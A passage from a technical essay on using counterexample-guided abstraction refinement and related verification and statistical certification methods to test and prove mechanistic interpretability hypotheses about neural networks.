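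Finally, the researcher can map the network's outputs across the subspace and mark where ordinary inputs lie. If the variable is real, inputs with different values of it should already lie in the regions that produce the corresponding outputs. If the inputs differ along one direction but the output changes along another, the alignment is probably parasitic. The pattern can be less clear, because two unrelated directions don't have to be at right angles. The method also works best in two dimensions. It would be impossible to sweep the full 256-dimensional subspaces that Pîslar and colleagues used for addition, and a two-dimensional slice could miss the directions that matter.

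## When to stop, and what can then be claimed

A hypothesis that has passed every check so far could still fail the next one, so a researcher needs a way to decide when to stop. CEGAR stops only when it has proved the property or found a real violation, and on a finite system it always eventually stops. Both guarantees have short proofs, but some of their assumptions do not hold when the concrete system is a neural network.

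### Why both of CEGAR's verdicts are correct

If the checker finds no violation in the abstraction, the concrete system has none either, because replacing each state in any concrete path with its group gives a path in the abstraction.

1. The path begins in an initial state, so its first group is initial too.
2. Each step goes from a member of one group to a member of the next, so the existential rule gives the abstraction a transition between those groups.
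3. All states in a group agree on every basic fact in the property, so the same facts hold at each position of both paths.

The abstraction therefore contains a path with the same facts in the same order. If the concrete path violated the property, the abstract path would too, and the checker would have reported it. Clarke and colleagues prove the general version, which also covers formulas containing further claims about every path from some later state.

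The argument works only for claims about every path. The traffic light's abstraction has a path that stays in "go" forever, so the claim "on some path, the light stops turning red" is true of the abstraction but false of the light.

The exact existential abstraction of a large design can take too much computation, so the tool built by Clarke and colleagues abstracts some parts of the design separately and then combines them. The result may contain transitions that the exact abstraction would not. It still includes every concrete path, so a verdict of "holds" is correct, but the extra transitions produce more spurious counterexamples to replay.

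The other verdict, a real violation, depends on the replay, which computes a set Sᵢ of concrete states for each position i on the abstract path. If the last set is non-empty, any state in it has, by definition, a predecessor in the previous set, and so on back to S₁, whose members are all initial. This chain of states is a concrete path through the same groups as the abstract path, so it also violates the property.

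### Termination on finite systems

Every refinement divides at least one group, so the number of groups goes up each time. No group is ever empty, so there can't be more groups than concrete states. Clarke and colleagues make this argument in their original paper. The five-variable program had 14 states and its coarse abstraction had 8 groups, so at most six refinements were possible, and one was enough.

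If the loop continues until each group contains a single concrete state, the abstraction is the concrete system itself. Every abstract path is then a concrete path, so no counterexample can be spurious and the next check must settle the question.

The bound has little practical value. Fujitsu's reduced design had about 500 latches, so the bound is 2⁵⁰⁰ groups, but the tool needed three refinements. The method is guaranteed to terminate, but it is useful because it usually does so long before reaching the limit.

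### A counter loop that runs forever

The termination argument fails if the system has infinitely many states. For example, a program might have one variable x, an unbounded integer that starts at 0 and increases by 1 at each step. The property to check is that x never equals −1, which is plainly true.

The initial abstraction has two groups, −1 and all other integers. The second group contains −2, which leads to −1, so the abstraction contains a violation. Suppose the checker always returns the shortest violation, and the tool groups irrelevant states with the bad ones, as the original CEGAR tool does. The loop then runs as follows.

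| Round | Groups | Abstract counterexample | Dead-end state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1; the rest | the rest, −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −1; 0; the rest | 0, the rest, −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | −1; 0; 1; the rest | 0, 1, the rest, −1 | 2 | −2 |

Each round separates one more number from the rest, and the rest always contains −2. Putting the irrelevant states with the dead-end ones doesn't help, because the tool then separates −2, −3, −4 and so on. Splitting the integers into "x is at least 0" and "x is negative" would have finished the proof in the first round, because the first group would lead only to itself.

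No spurious counterexample recurs in this example, a property that *The Impact of Alternation* (2017) calls progress. Progress does not guarantee termination, since there can always be another counterexample.

If the system were finite, the loop would terminate, but only in theory. A counter stored as a 32-bit machine integer overflows after its largest positive value and then counts up through the negative numbers to −1. The property is false for such a counter, but the loop would need more than four billion refinements to find the real violation.

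Jhala and McMillan report in *A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* that the heuristics then in use often diverged on simple examples. Their interpolation-based method eventually finds predicates that prove the property if any exist in the chosen logical theory. No method can find such predicates for every program, because model checking infinite-state systems is undecidable. *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement* (2017) gives this as the reason its own loop may not stop.

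*Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* describes a program with only one state for which calculating predicates backwards through the instructions never gives an exact abstraction. The paper suggests adding predicates that describe the concrete state itself if several rounds bring no improvement.

The loop is still sound on an infinite system. If it stops, its answer is right, because the proofs that its verdicts are correct don't require the system to be finite. A researcher who runs out of time before it stops has no verdict rather than a false one.

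### Premises that fail for neural networks

A model checker searches every path of the abstraction, but a researcher runs only a sample of interventions. In the two-unit network for AND, the unrotated alignment failed on one of its sixteen base–source pairs. Ten pairs drawn at random with replacement would miss that failure slightly more than half the time. By the earlier 3/ρ rule, if a hypothesis passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Passing more tests lowers this bound but never brings it to zero, and the bound applies only to the kind of test the researcher sampled.

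Activations make termination hard to guarantee. In mathematical descriptions of networks, they are real numbers, and *Inductive Reachability Witnesses* (2020) points out that CEGAR-based checkers cannot guarantee both termination and completeness for such variables. A computer stores activations with finite precision, so strictly speaking the network is a finite system. But GPT-2 small has 768 activations at each position in a layer, and at 32 bits each they have up to 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible patterns, too many for refinement to exhaust in practice.

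A fixed set of inputs does limit the number of splits. With 512 prompts, a variable can have at most 512 values that make any difference to the tests, so it can be split at most 511 times. The result would then be a lookup table with one value per prompt, which explains nothing. Refining as far as possible in CEGAR is equally uninformative about how the system works, but it still shows whether the property holds. An interpretability hypothesis isn't used to check a separate property, so its usefulness depends on being much smaller than the network. The stopping rule therefore needs both a size limit and a required accuracy, set before the loop begins.

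Progress can fail too, because researchers usually retrain the alignment after a revision. In the AND network, for example, the first alignment used the direction of h₁ and failed only on the pair with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1). If a researcher retrained the direction on that pair alone, gradient descent would keep turning it until the output for the pair was as high as possible, at 32.5 degrees from h₁.

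| Base | Source | Predicted output | Output at 0 degrees | Output at 32.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | true | −0.26 (false) | 0.15 (true) |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | true | 0.08 (true) | −0.15 (false) |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | true | 0.42 (true) | −0.22 (false) |

The retraining fixes one pair and breaks two, so IIA falls from 15/16 to 14/16. At 20 degrees all sixteen pairs pass, but the failed pair alone doesn't determine that angle. If the researcher retrained on only the two new failures, the old one might return, and the loop could keep cycling through the same failures.

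Keeping a list of all past tests and rejecting any revision that fails one of them prevents this. Each hypothesis then has to include its alignment, because the same high-level model with a new alignment makes a different claim about the network. If the set of possible hypotheses were fixed and finite, the rule would also guarantee termination, because each failure would permanently eliminate at least one hypothesis.

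### Interventional Separation Selection

Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), which Khanzadeh and colleagues tried on image classifiers, turns this idea into a stopping rule. The researcher decides which interventions to allow, gives each one a cost that measures how far it departs from the observed input, and sets a cost limit R.

1. Start with every candidate model that fits the observed data.
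2. Find an allowed intervention, costing at most R, on which two of the candidates predict different results.
3. Run it on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no such intervention separates any two of the survivors.

Their theorem assumes that the true model is among the candidates (realizability) and that the system's responses to interventions are exact, so ISS never discards the true model. At least two candidates predict different results for each intervention, so running it eliminates at least one. Starting from N candidates, ISS therefore stops after at most N − 1 interventions. The remaining candidates then agree on every allowed intervention within the cost limit. Since the true model is one of them, they all predict the results of those interventions correctly, including those never run.

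This proof has much the same structure as CEGAR's, although the comparison does not seem to appear in print. CEGAR's abstraction contains every behaviour of the concrete system, and the surviving candidates' predictions for an allowed intervention likewise always include the real result. A deterministic high-level model does not guarantee this, and a set of observed outputs guarantees it only for the tests already run. Both procedures also end because a bounded number changes in only one direction. The number of groups rises in CEGAR, and the number of candidates falls in ISS.

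Continuous variables allow infinitely many candidates, so N − 1 no longer limits the number of steps. Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore set a tolerance ε and ignore disagreements smaller than that. After an intervention, ISS keeps the candidates whose predictions are within η of the measured answer, where η is the largest possible measurement error. The predictions of any two remaining candidates for that intervention differ by at most 2η. If 2η is less than ε, repeating the intervention can't separate them, so ISS runs each allowed intervention at most once and must stop if only finitely many are allowed.

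The experiment on coloured digits used a tolerance of 0.05 in the network's output probability and eleven possible colours, from green to red. At the lower of two cost limits, each image had about 210 allowed edits. ISS ran 13.6 interventions on average, so its certificate covered nearly 200 edits it had not run. The researchers then ran all of them to check. Across all their settings, the true model was among the candidates in 1,728 runs, and the certificate was correct in every one. At the higher limit, each image had about 760 allowed edits and ISS needed an average of 37.6 interventions.

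A simpler version allowed only pure red and pure green. The observed images did not determine six yes-or-no facts about each network, leaving 2⁶ = 64 candidates. ISS never needed more than six image edits to certify a network at a limit of two changes. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so no procedure could guarantee fewer than six edits.

These certificates are much stronger than an IIA from a random sample, but they depend entirely on realizability, which means that the true model is among the candidates. For about 4 per cent of the images it was not, and 12 per cent of the certificates for those images were false. The procedure can do little about this. Suppose the two equivalent formulas for the logic task are the only candidates. The output can only be true or false, so any intervention on which they disagree rules out exactly one of them. A single test would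 therefore "certify" the other, even if the network used neither.

The three bypass networks in the main experiment had a less obvious form of the same problem. When the researchers allowed only image edits, the certificates were correct because the candidates described the networks' behaviour accurately. When they also allowed changes to the bypassed unit, 37 per cent of the certificates were false at the lower cost limit and nearly all were false at the higher one.

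At the higher limit, random testing from the start caught more of these errors than adding twenty random tests at the end. It showed in 97 per cent of runs that no candidate was right, but used about three times the resources of ISS. Passing twenty random tests is limited evidence, because a certificate that is wrong on 5 per cent of the allowed interventions has a 36 per cent chance of passing all twenty.

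ISS also solves a narrower problem than a refinement loop does. It chooses among candidates already listed, while refinement adds a candidate because the existing ones have failed. A researcher could combine the two by running ISS on the current list, following it with random tests, and splitting a variable if either step eliminated every candidate. But each split creates a new list, so the limit of N − 1 interventions applies to each round, not to the whole loop.

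Most networks would also need a learned alignment first. The audited networks had a single unit for each digit, so the researchers knew where to look. To check the stopping condition, they had to search the full set of candidates with an exact solver, because agreement among a sample proves nothing about the rest. The search was possible because the unknown quantities affected the output nearly linearly. It would be far harder if the candidates included every possible rotation of a layer in a language model.

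### Certified Interventional Fidelity

A researcher who can't list the candidates can still estimate how often one hypothesis is right. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Amir Asiaee treats a score such as IIA as the average over a stated population of inputs and interventions, and calculates how far the measured score could be from the true one. For n independent tests, with n fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

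√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points.

The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher checks the score repeatedly and stops when it looks good, since every check is another chance to be misled by luck. A simple correction is to divide the permitted error among all possible stopping points. After n tests, the margin uses

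δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

in place of δ. These values add up to δ over all n, so the chance that the true score ever falls outside the margin is at most δ. The researcher can then look after every test and stop at any time. The margin after 1,000 tests becomes 9.5 points, more than twice as wide.

Asiaee's preferred method is less wasteful. For each possible failure rate m, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against m before every test. If m is the true rate, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method rules out every rate against which the gambler has reached 20 units. The remaining range narrows quickly when the results hardly vary, as happens when failures are rare.

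The betting method needed far fewer tests than the Hoeffding method for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee made a reduced version of the network by keeping the 256 units, out of 512 in one hidden layer, whose activity varied most. Each test swapped some of those units' values between two images in both networks and checked whether the networks gave the same answer. They did in about 99 per cent of tests. To certify an agreement of at least 0.90, the betting method needed 64 tests and the Hoeffding method needed 1,141. To certify 0.95, the betting method needed 252 and the Hoeffding method 6,888. The betting method is practical for language models too. For a known 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small, 102 tests were enough to certify that the circuit restored at least 90 per cent of the measured behaviour.

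A certificate of this kind applies only to the population of interventions from which the tests were drawn. In the tests above, each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, so a typical test changed about 26 of the 256 units. With a 50 per cent chance, which changes about 128, agreement for the same reduced network dropped from 0.99 to 0.69, and none of the reduced networks could reach 0.90. Whether "certified at 0.90" is true therefore depends on the population of interventions, so a report of the certificate needs to state it.

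### Searching for failures without distorting the score

A refinement loop needs failures, so a researcher will want to test more often where earlier tests failed. The plain average of the results would then be too low. Asiaee corrects for this by mixing two ways of choosing interventions. Let Π be the distribution that the claim is about, q̃ a distribution that concentrates on likely failures, and α the share of tests drawn from q̃. Then

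q = (1 − α)Π + αq̃

w = Π / q, which is at most 1/(1 − α)

estimate = (1/n) × Σ wₜYₜ

where Yₜ is the result of test t and wₜ is the weight of the intervention used in it. An intervention that the search chooses twice as often as Π would have done counts half as much each time, so the estimate is right on average. The search can use all the results so far, provided it fixes q before seeing the next one.

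For example, the earlier hypothesis with the single variable M fails whenever the source has o1 and o2 true and o3 false, which is one source in eight. Suppose α is 0.3 and q̃ always picks that source. The tests then use it 38.75 per cent of the time, and the plain average gives an IIA of about 61 per cent. Weighting each failure by 0.125/0.3875, or about 0.32, corrects the estimated failure rate to 12.5 per cent and the IIA to 87.5 per cent.

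This kind of search can make certification slower. For the reduced digit network, it raised the number of tests needed to certify 0.90 from 64 to 131. In a harder case, with agreement of about 0.92, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 tests over five runs, while a search guided by past failures needed 3,800. This is partly because a few results with high weights make the estimate less stable.

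The search guided by past failures also had no clear advantage in exposing a poor hypothesis. It needed a median of 118 tests to show that agreement was below 0.70, while random sampling needed 88, although the guided search needed fewer tests in three of the five matched runs. Failures were common in that case, so random tests found plenty of them. Guided search should help more when failures are rare and similar to one another. It therefore seems sensible to use guided tests to find failures and random tests to certify the final score.

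### Fresh tests after each revision

Asiaee's guarantee applies to a single hypothesis that the researcher fixed before testing began. Past results may influence which test to run next, but not the hypothesis being tested. A refinement loop breaks this condition in every round because it revises the hypothesis in response to failed tests.

Suppose a hypothesis fails on 50 of 1,000 random tests, and the researcher adds an exception for each of those 50 cases. The revised hypothesis scores 100 per cent on the old tests but would still score about 95 per cent on new ones, because the exceptions almost never apply. A real improvement would also score 100 per cent on the old tests, so the researcher can't use them to tell the two apart.

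Choosing among several revisions has a similar effect, even if none of them memorises anything. If 20 revisions are each right 90 per cent of the time, and each is scored on its own 100 random tests, the best will typically score about 95 per cent through luck alone. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends correcting for this by dividing the permitted error δ by the number of hypotheses compared.

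Khanzadeh and colleagues face the same problem with samples of candidates. To choose an intervention, ISS can use a random sample of the remaining candidates to estimate how evenly the intervention would divide them. After the result comes in, the sampled candidates that survive no longer represent all the survivors, because the sample influenced which intervention ISS ran. The researchers therefore draw a new sample whenever they estimate how often the survivors are wrong.

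In a refinement loop, old tests can still rule out a revision that breaks something, but the score has to come from new tests, which can be few. Suppose the researcher wants 95 per cent confidence across the whole loop that no hypothesis gets a certificate unless its IIA is at least 90 per cent. Allowing an error probability of 6 × 0.05/(π²k²) in round k keeps the total below 5 per cent however many rounds there are. If the hypothesis passes every new test, 34 tests are enough in the first round and 77 in the tenth.

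New pairs made from old prompts don't count as fresh. The 512 prompts about filled containers give 261,632 swaps, but a revision fitted to those prompts may do well on all of their swaps and poorly on other prompts. The swaps also share prompts, so they lack the independence that these formulas require. It is safest to draw both a new base and a new source for each test.

A loop that follows these rules would go as follows.

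1. Before starting, state the population of inputs and interventions, the required IIA, the class of alignment maps and the largest acceptable high-level model.
2. Revise the hypothesis using any tests at all, including guided searches for failures.
3. Fix the high-level model and its alignment, then run random tests on new inputs.
4. Stop if the tests certify the required IIA. Otherwise, add the failures to the old tests and return to step 2.
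5. Give up if the next revision would exceed the size limit.

Stopping at step 4 supports a claim such as "on inputs and swaps of this kind, this high-level model with this alignment predicts at least 90 per cent of the network's answers". This claim allows up to one failure in ten, whereas CEGAR rejects a property after a single real counterexample. It also covers only predictive accuracy, so a parasite feature could support the same claim as a variable that the network really uses.

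## Refinement loops on neural networks that prove their results

Several refinement loops on neural networks are designed to prove claims that hold without exception, which a certified IIA can't do. Most of them leave out named intermediate variables and check a property that is easier to state, for example that certain pixels determine the network's answer or that a small circuit reproduces its output.

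### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its state, a vector of numbers, after each symbol. A network that accepts or rejects sequences does the same job as a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and a table giving the next state for each current state and symbol. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) look for a small automaton that gives the same answers as a trained network.

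The tool uses two simplified models of the network. L\*, a learning algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, builds a candidate automaton by querying the network on particular sequences. Separately, the tool divides the network's possible state vectors into regions, starting with one region that contains them all. It then compares the automaton with the regions.

1. Feed the same sequences to both, and record which automaton state goes with each region. If the network's own answer ever differs from the automaton's, return that sequence to L\* as a counterexample.
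2. If a region has to go with two different automaton states, find a continuation after which those states give different answers. The automaton then predicts different answers for the two extended sequences, while the regions predict the same answer.
3. Run the network on both extended sequences. If it disagrees with the automaton on either, L\* revises the automaton.
4. If it agrees with the automaton on both, split the region so that the two state vectors are in different parts, and compare again.

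For example, suppose the network accepts sequences with an even number of a's, and L\* has proposed the correct automaton, with states "even" and "odd". The single region corresponds to "even" after the empty sequence and to "odd" after "a". The network accepts the empty sequence and rejects "a", as the automaton predicts, so the tool splits the region.

Running the network serves the same purpose as replay in CEGAR, except that it can correct either the automaton or the regions. Every counterexample the loop returns is real, and every split separates state vectors that the network treats differently. But the loop is not sound, because the regions can omit some of the network's behavior. Each region takes its transitions from one sampled vector, whereas existential abstraction uses every member of a group. Weiss and colleagues point out that the automaton can agree with the regions without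 being equivalent to the network. In one experiment, the loop accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

It still worked well on networks that had learned simple rules. For each of seven standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states, it recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds. On randomly generated languages, with networks of up to 500 units per layer and a limit of 30 seconds, it recovered the intended language exactly in 36 of 54 experiments.

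The loop also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise balanced parentheses with perfect accuracy on about 44,600 training sequences, but the loop found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted. Random sampling with the same time limit found none. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had perfect scores on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples, yet it accepted a string without an @ sign. That network's behaviour was too complicated for a small automaton to capture. After 178 seconds, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy was close to random.

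More recent work on transformers aims to extract programs instead of automata. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a method by Huang and colleagues that rewrites a trained transformer as a program in RASP, a language whose operations mirror a transformer's, then uses causal interventions to find a small part of the program that is sufficient. So far, the method has recovered readable programs from small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks.

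An automaton predicts the effects of some interventions. A recurrent network carries information about earlier input only in its state vector. If a researcher replaces the whole vector partway through a base sequence with one from a source sequence, the network behaves as if it had read the start of the source followed by the rest of the base. That combined sequence is an ordinary input, so an automaton that is right about every ordinary input is also right about every such swap. But it makes no prediction about replacing only part of the vector, so it can't show where the network stores a quantity such as the number of open parentheses.

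### Merging and splitting neurons

A neural network verifier takes a set of inputs and tries to prove that none of them leads to an unsafe output. The problem is NP-complete, and verifiers often can't handle large networks. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2020) applies abstraction refinement to the network itself, so that the verifier can work on a smaller one. Several groups have since developed the idea, mostly to prove that small changes to an input can't alter the network's answer.

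In 2023, Ladner and Althoff published a way to keep the smaller network an over-approximation. Their method calculates the range of values each neuron in a group can take, removes the group, and adds the resulting range of contributions to the next layer. The smaller network then outputs a range instead of a single number, and this range always contains the original network's output.

An example network takes an input x between 0 and 1. It has three hidden neurons, h₁ = x + 1, h₂ = x and h₃ = x, and its output is h₁ − h₂ + 0.1h₃. The property to prove is that the output is always above 0.5.

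| Neurons kept | Range of outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 2.1 | Possible violation |
| h₁ and h₂ | 1 to 1.1 | Property proved |
| All three | 1 to 1.1 | Property proved |

With every neuron removed, the abstraction no longer includes the fact that h₁ and h₂ rise together, so it allows h₁ to be at its lowest while h₂ is at its highest. This never happens in the original network, and running that network on any input shows that the violation is spurious. Restoring h₁ and h₂ is enough for the proof, so h₃ can stay merged, much as o2 could stay out of the abstraction of the five-variable program.

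### Explanations that shrink

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) use this construction to explain why an image classifier gave a particular answer. Their explanation is a set of pixels sufficient for the answer, meaning that if those pixels keep their values, changing the others within a stated limit cannot alter the predicted class. The whole image is trivially sufficient, so the aim is to remove as many pixels from the set as possible while keeping it sufficient.

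The loop starts with the whole image and an abstract network that keeps 10 per cent of the neurons. It then considers each pixel in turn:

1. Ask the verifier whether the remaining pixels would still be sufficient in the abstract network without this one. If so, remove the pixel.
2. Otherwise, take the input that the verifier returns as a counterexample and run the original network on it.
3. If the original network also changes its answer, the counterexample is real and the pixel has to stay.
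4. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious. Restore another 10 per cent of the neurons and try again.

Every explanation the loop produces is sufficient for the original network, because the abstract network's range contains the original output. The early explanations are larger than necessary, since it's often impossible to prove that a pixel is irrelevant using a coarse network. They shrink as the loop restores neurons. When the loop finishes, removing any remaining pixel would make the explanation insufficient. Unlike with CEGAR, a researcher who runs out of time still has a valid result.

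The following times are averages per image. Anchors, a common method that relies on sampling, takes about a second but offers no proof.

| Images | Time with the full network | Time with refinement | Anchors explanations that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 208 seconds | 122 seconds | 25 per cent |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 1,838 seconds | 1,181 seconds | 3 per cent |
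| Traffic signs | 23,504 seconds | 10,235 seconds | 17 per cent |

Refinement cuts the time by between a third and a little over half, but a traffic sign still takes nearly three hours. The networks are also small by current standards, and the digit classifier has just seven hidden layers of 200 neurons. Each proof covers only one image and changes of at most 0.01 in each pixel's value for the digits and signs, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10.

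The loop can also produce different explanations for the same image, depending on the order in which it considers the pixels. On digits, starting with the pixels that had the least influence gave explanations averaging 153 pixels, compared with 231 when the loop went through the pixels in their natural order.

### Causes of failure in stochastic systems

The loop in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* does return named variables, because the variables in its concrete system are already named. That system is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each transition. In one case study, each state gives a car's position, velocity and acceleration, and the car fails if it doesn't climb a hill in time. Roughly, an event is a cause of failure if failing by way of that event is more probable than failing without it, with any chosen background conditions held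 equal.

A small example shows why the loop has to refine its abstraction. In the full model, the car has a 0.345 probability of failing through the state with position 0.3, velocity 0.01 and forward acceleration. The probability of failing without passing through that state is 0.15, so the state is a cause of failure. The first abstraction merges this state with two others. The merged state could behave like any of the three, so the tool can calculate only a range for each probability.

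The tool accepts a cause only if its lowest probability of leading to failure is above the highest probability of failing without it. For the merged state, the lowest is 0.1 and the highest without it is 0.15, so the tool finds no cause. It then separates the three members, and the original state passes the test with 0.345 against 0.15. This worst-case comparison supports the soundness theorem, under which any cause found in the abstraction is also a cause in the full model.

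The loop has no replay step. When the tool finds no cause, it can't determine whether the abstraction is too coarse or no cause exists. It chooses the next state to split by a rule of thumb, either the state whose members have the most distinct behaviours or the one with the widest range of failure probabilities. If no cause exists, the loop may have to restore the whole model to establish that.

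The largest chain had 47,915 states. The savings were greatest for an F-16 autopilot model with 13,842 states, where a direct search took 9,582 seconds and refinement took 396 seconds with one rule and 634 with the other. On small models, refinement sometimes took longer than a direct search.

Neural networks controlled the car and a lunar lander in these experiments, but the states describe the vehicles, not the networks' activations. The researchers also generated the transition probabilities at random to simulate noise. The theorem therefore applies to the chain they built, and the causes are realistic only to the extent that the chain is.

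### Circuits with formal guarantees

Work on circuits deals more directly with the network's internals. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's for a continuous range of inputs, not just for samples. The verifier works on a combined network in which the original and the circuit receive the same input.

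The basic search runs in the opposite direction to CEGAR. It starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit is still faithful. If the outputs of the smaller circuit and the whole network differ by more than δ on some input, that input is a counterexample and the component stays.

On a network for handwritten digits, circuits found by sampling had about 13 neurons and took 0.3 seconds to find, while proven circuits had about 16 neurons and took ten minutes. Only 19 per cent of the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole input range. Across four image benchmarks, that share ranged from 9.5 to 46.5 per cent, so circuits that pass tests on samples often fail on nearby inputs.

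As a second guarantee, Hadad and colleagues prove that the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's when the components outside the circuit take any combination of activations that some input in a continuous range can produce. This amounts to predicting that an interchange intervention on everything outside the circuit will barely change the output. The proof covers every source input in the range, but only for a fixed list of base inputs.

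Hadad and colleagues also look for the smallest faithful circuit, using a loop more like CEGAR. It collects blocking sets, which are groups of components that can't all be missing from a faithful circuit. It then proposes the smallest set of components that includes at least one member of every blocking set found so far. If the verifier proves this candidate faithful, no smaller faithful circuit exists. If not, the loop looks for larger blocking sets and tries again. This conclusion holds only if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, which they prove under certain conditions on the ranges.

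A network may have more than one minimal circuit. In one of their toy examples, six components feed an exclusive or, and the final output is the second input, x₂. One component carries x₂, so it is a faithful circuit by itself. Two other components carry x₁ and "exactly one of x₁ and x₂", which together also give x₂. Neither circuit contains an unnecessary component, but they compute the output differently.

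Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove something different, that a circuit would stay the same if the examples used to find it changed slightly. They repeatedly delete a random part of the dataset, run any circuit-discovery method on what remains, and count how often it selects each component. Components with nearly unanimous votes go in or out, and the method abstains on the rest. If the chance of deleting each example is p and the required vote is τ, the decisions hold for any

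r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, up to a chosen probability of error. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for example, r is 5. The method works on GPT-2 small, where the circuits needed up to 80 per cent fewer connections for the same or better accuracy. But the certificate covers stability, not faithfulness, so a discovery method that consistently chose the wrong component would also earn one.

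### A verified program inside a language model

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) comes closest to proving that part of a language model carries out a readable algorithm. One task is to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. A solver looks for an input on which the circuit and a short symbolic program choose differently. If it proves that none exists, the two are equivalent on the stated set of inputs. The solver also checks that every connection in the circuit matters for at least one input, and that neither irrelevant changes to the prompt nor small changes to the final activations affect the choice.

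In a model with about 8,000 parameters, circuits for this task and for choosing a closing bracket passed all four checks on 128 inputs each. With so few inputs, running them all is enough to establish equivalence. The solver is needed mainly for the changes to the activations, because there are infinitely many of them.

Circuits extracted from a model the size of GPT-2 small were repeatedly almost exact but failed on some new inputs. Somani therefore changed the model. The final version uses symbolic programs in place of some attention heads and has no layer normalization, a step that rescales activations and is hard for solvers to handle. A three-connection circuit for quotation marks then passed all four checks on 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds. The circuit for brackets was exact only when it kept all 144 heads, even though the two tasks call for the same algorithm.

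The proof therefore applies to a model that Somani partly built to be provable, and doesn't show how the original model chose quotation marks. Installing a program in a network also doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. Ordinary retraining restored the small model's right answers, but the model learned to bypass the program. Somani had to penalise the bypass during training, and in the larger model trained only parameters that have no effect when the program is switched off.

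### Choosing between a proof and an interchange test

The loops address different questions, and most of their results don't involve intermediate variables. Sufficient explanations, for example, can't distinguish the two equivalent formulas for the logic task, (o1 AND o2) OR o3 and (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3). If o3 is true, o3 alone is a sufficient explanation for the answer "true" under either formula. The formulas also have the same sufficient explanations for every other input, because sufficiency depends only on how inputs determine outputs. Telling the formulas apart requires an interchange intervention.

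| What the researcher needs to know | Suitable method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any input in a given range breaks a stated rule | Verification with merged neurons | Small networks and narrow ranges |
| Which parts of one input settle the answer | Provable explanations | One input at a time |
| Which components are enough to reproduce the output | Verified circuits | No account of what the components represent |
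| What rule a recurrent network follows | Automaton extraction | No proof of equivalence |
| Which intermediate values the network computes | Interchange interventions | No proof for untested inputs |

A proof is worth the effort when a single exception would matter and the researcher can state the rule and the range of inputs exactly. Interchange tests are better when the researcher wants to know how the network reaches its answer, or when the network is too large for a verifier. A researcher can also combine them, for example by proving that a circuit is sufficient and then testing hypotheses about variables only inside it. Interpretations can also help with proofs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Gross and colleagues used an interpretation of a small model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

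A bound on the difference between two models can also be turned into a minimum IIA. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does this for a network and a reduced version of it. The two must give the same answer after an intervention if no output score differs by more than ε and the original's winning score leads by more than 2ε. The failure rate is therefore at most the share of interventions with a lead of 2ε or less, plus D/ε², where D is the average of the squared largest difference. If D is 0.01, ε is 0.5 and 3 per cent of interventions have a lead of 1 or less, the failure rate is at most 3 + 4 = 7 per cent, so the IIA is at least 93 per cent. However, the "high-level model" here is a smaller network whose units are still unnamed.

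Khanzadeh and colleagues do give a guarantee for models with named variables, provided that the true model is among the candidates. But their loop can require a lot of computation. They prove that deciding whether any intervention within a cost limit can distinguish two candidates is NP-complete, even when every variable is either true or false and has at most two direct causes. The problem becomes manageable if each intervention may change only a few variables.

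A verifier could in principle check a named variable directly, though none of these studies appears to have tried this. It would use the combined network that Hadad and colleagues use for activations outside a circuit, but swap only the activations aligned with the variable. It would then search a range of source inputs that all give the variable the same value, looking for any output that differs from the high-level model's prediction. A learned rotation would add only a linear step, which verifiers handle easily. The researcher would have to fix the alignment in advance and specify exactly which inputs give the variable each value, which is much easier for o4 than for a concept such as the language of a city.
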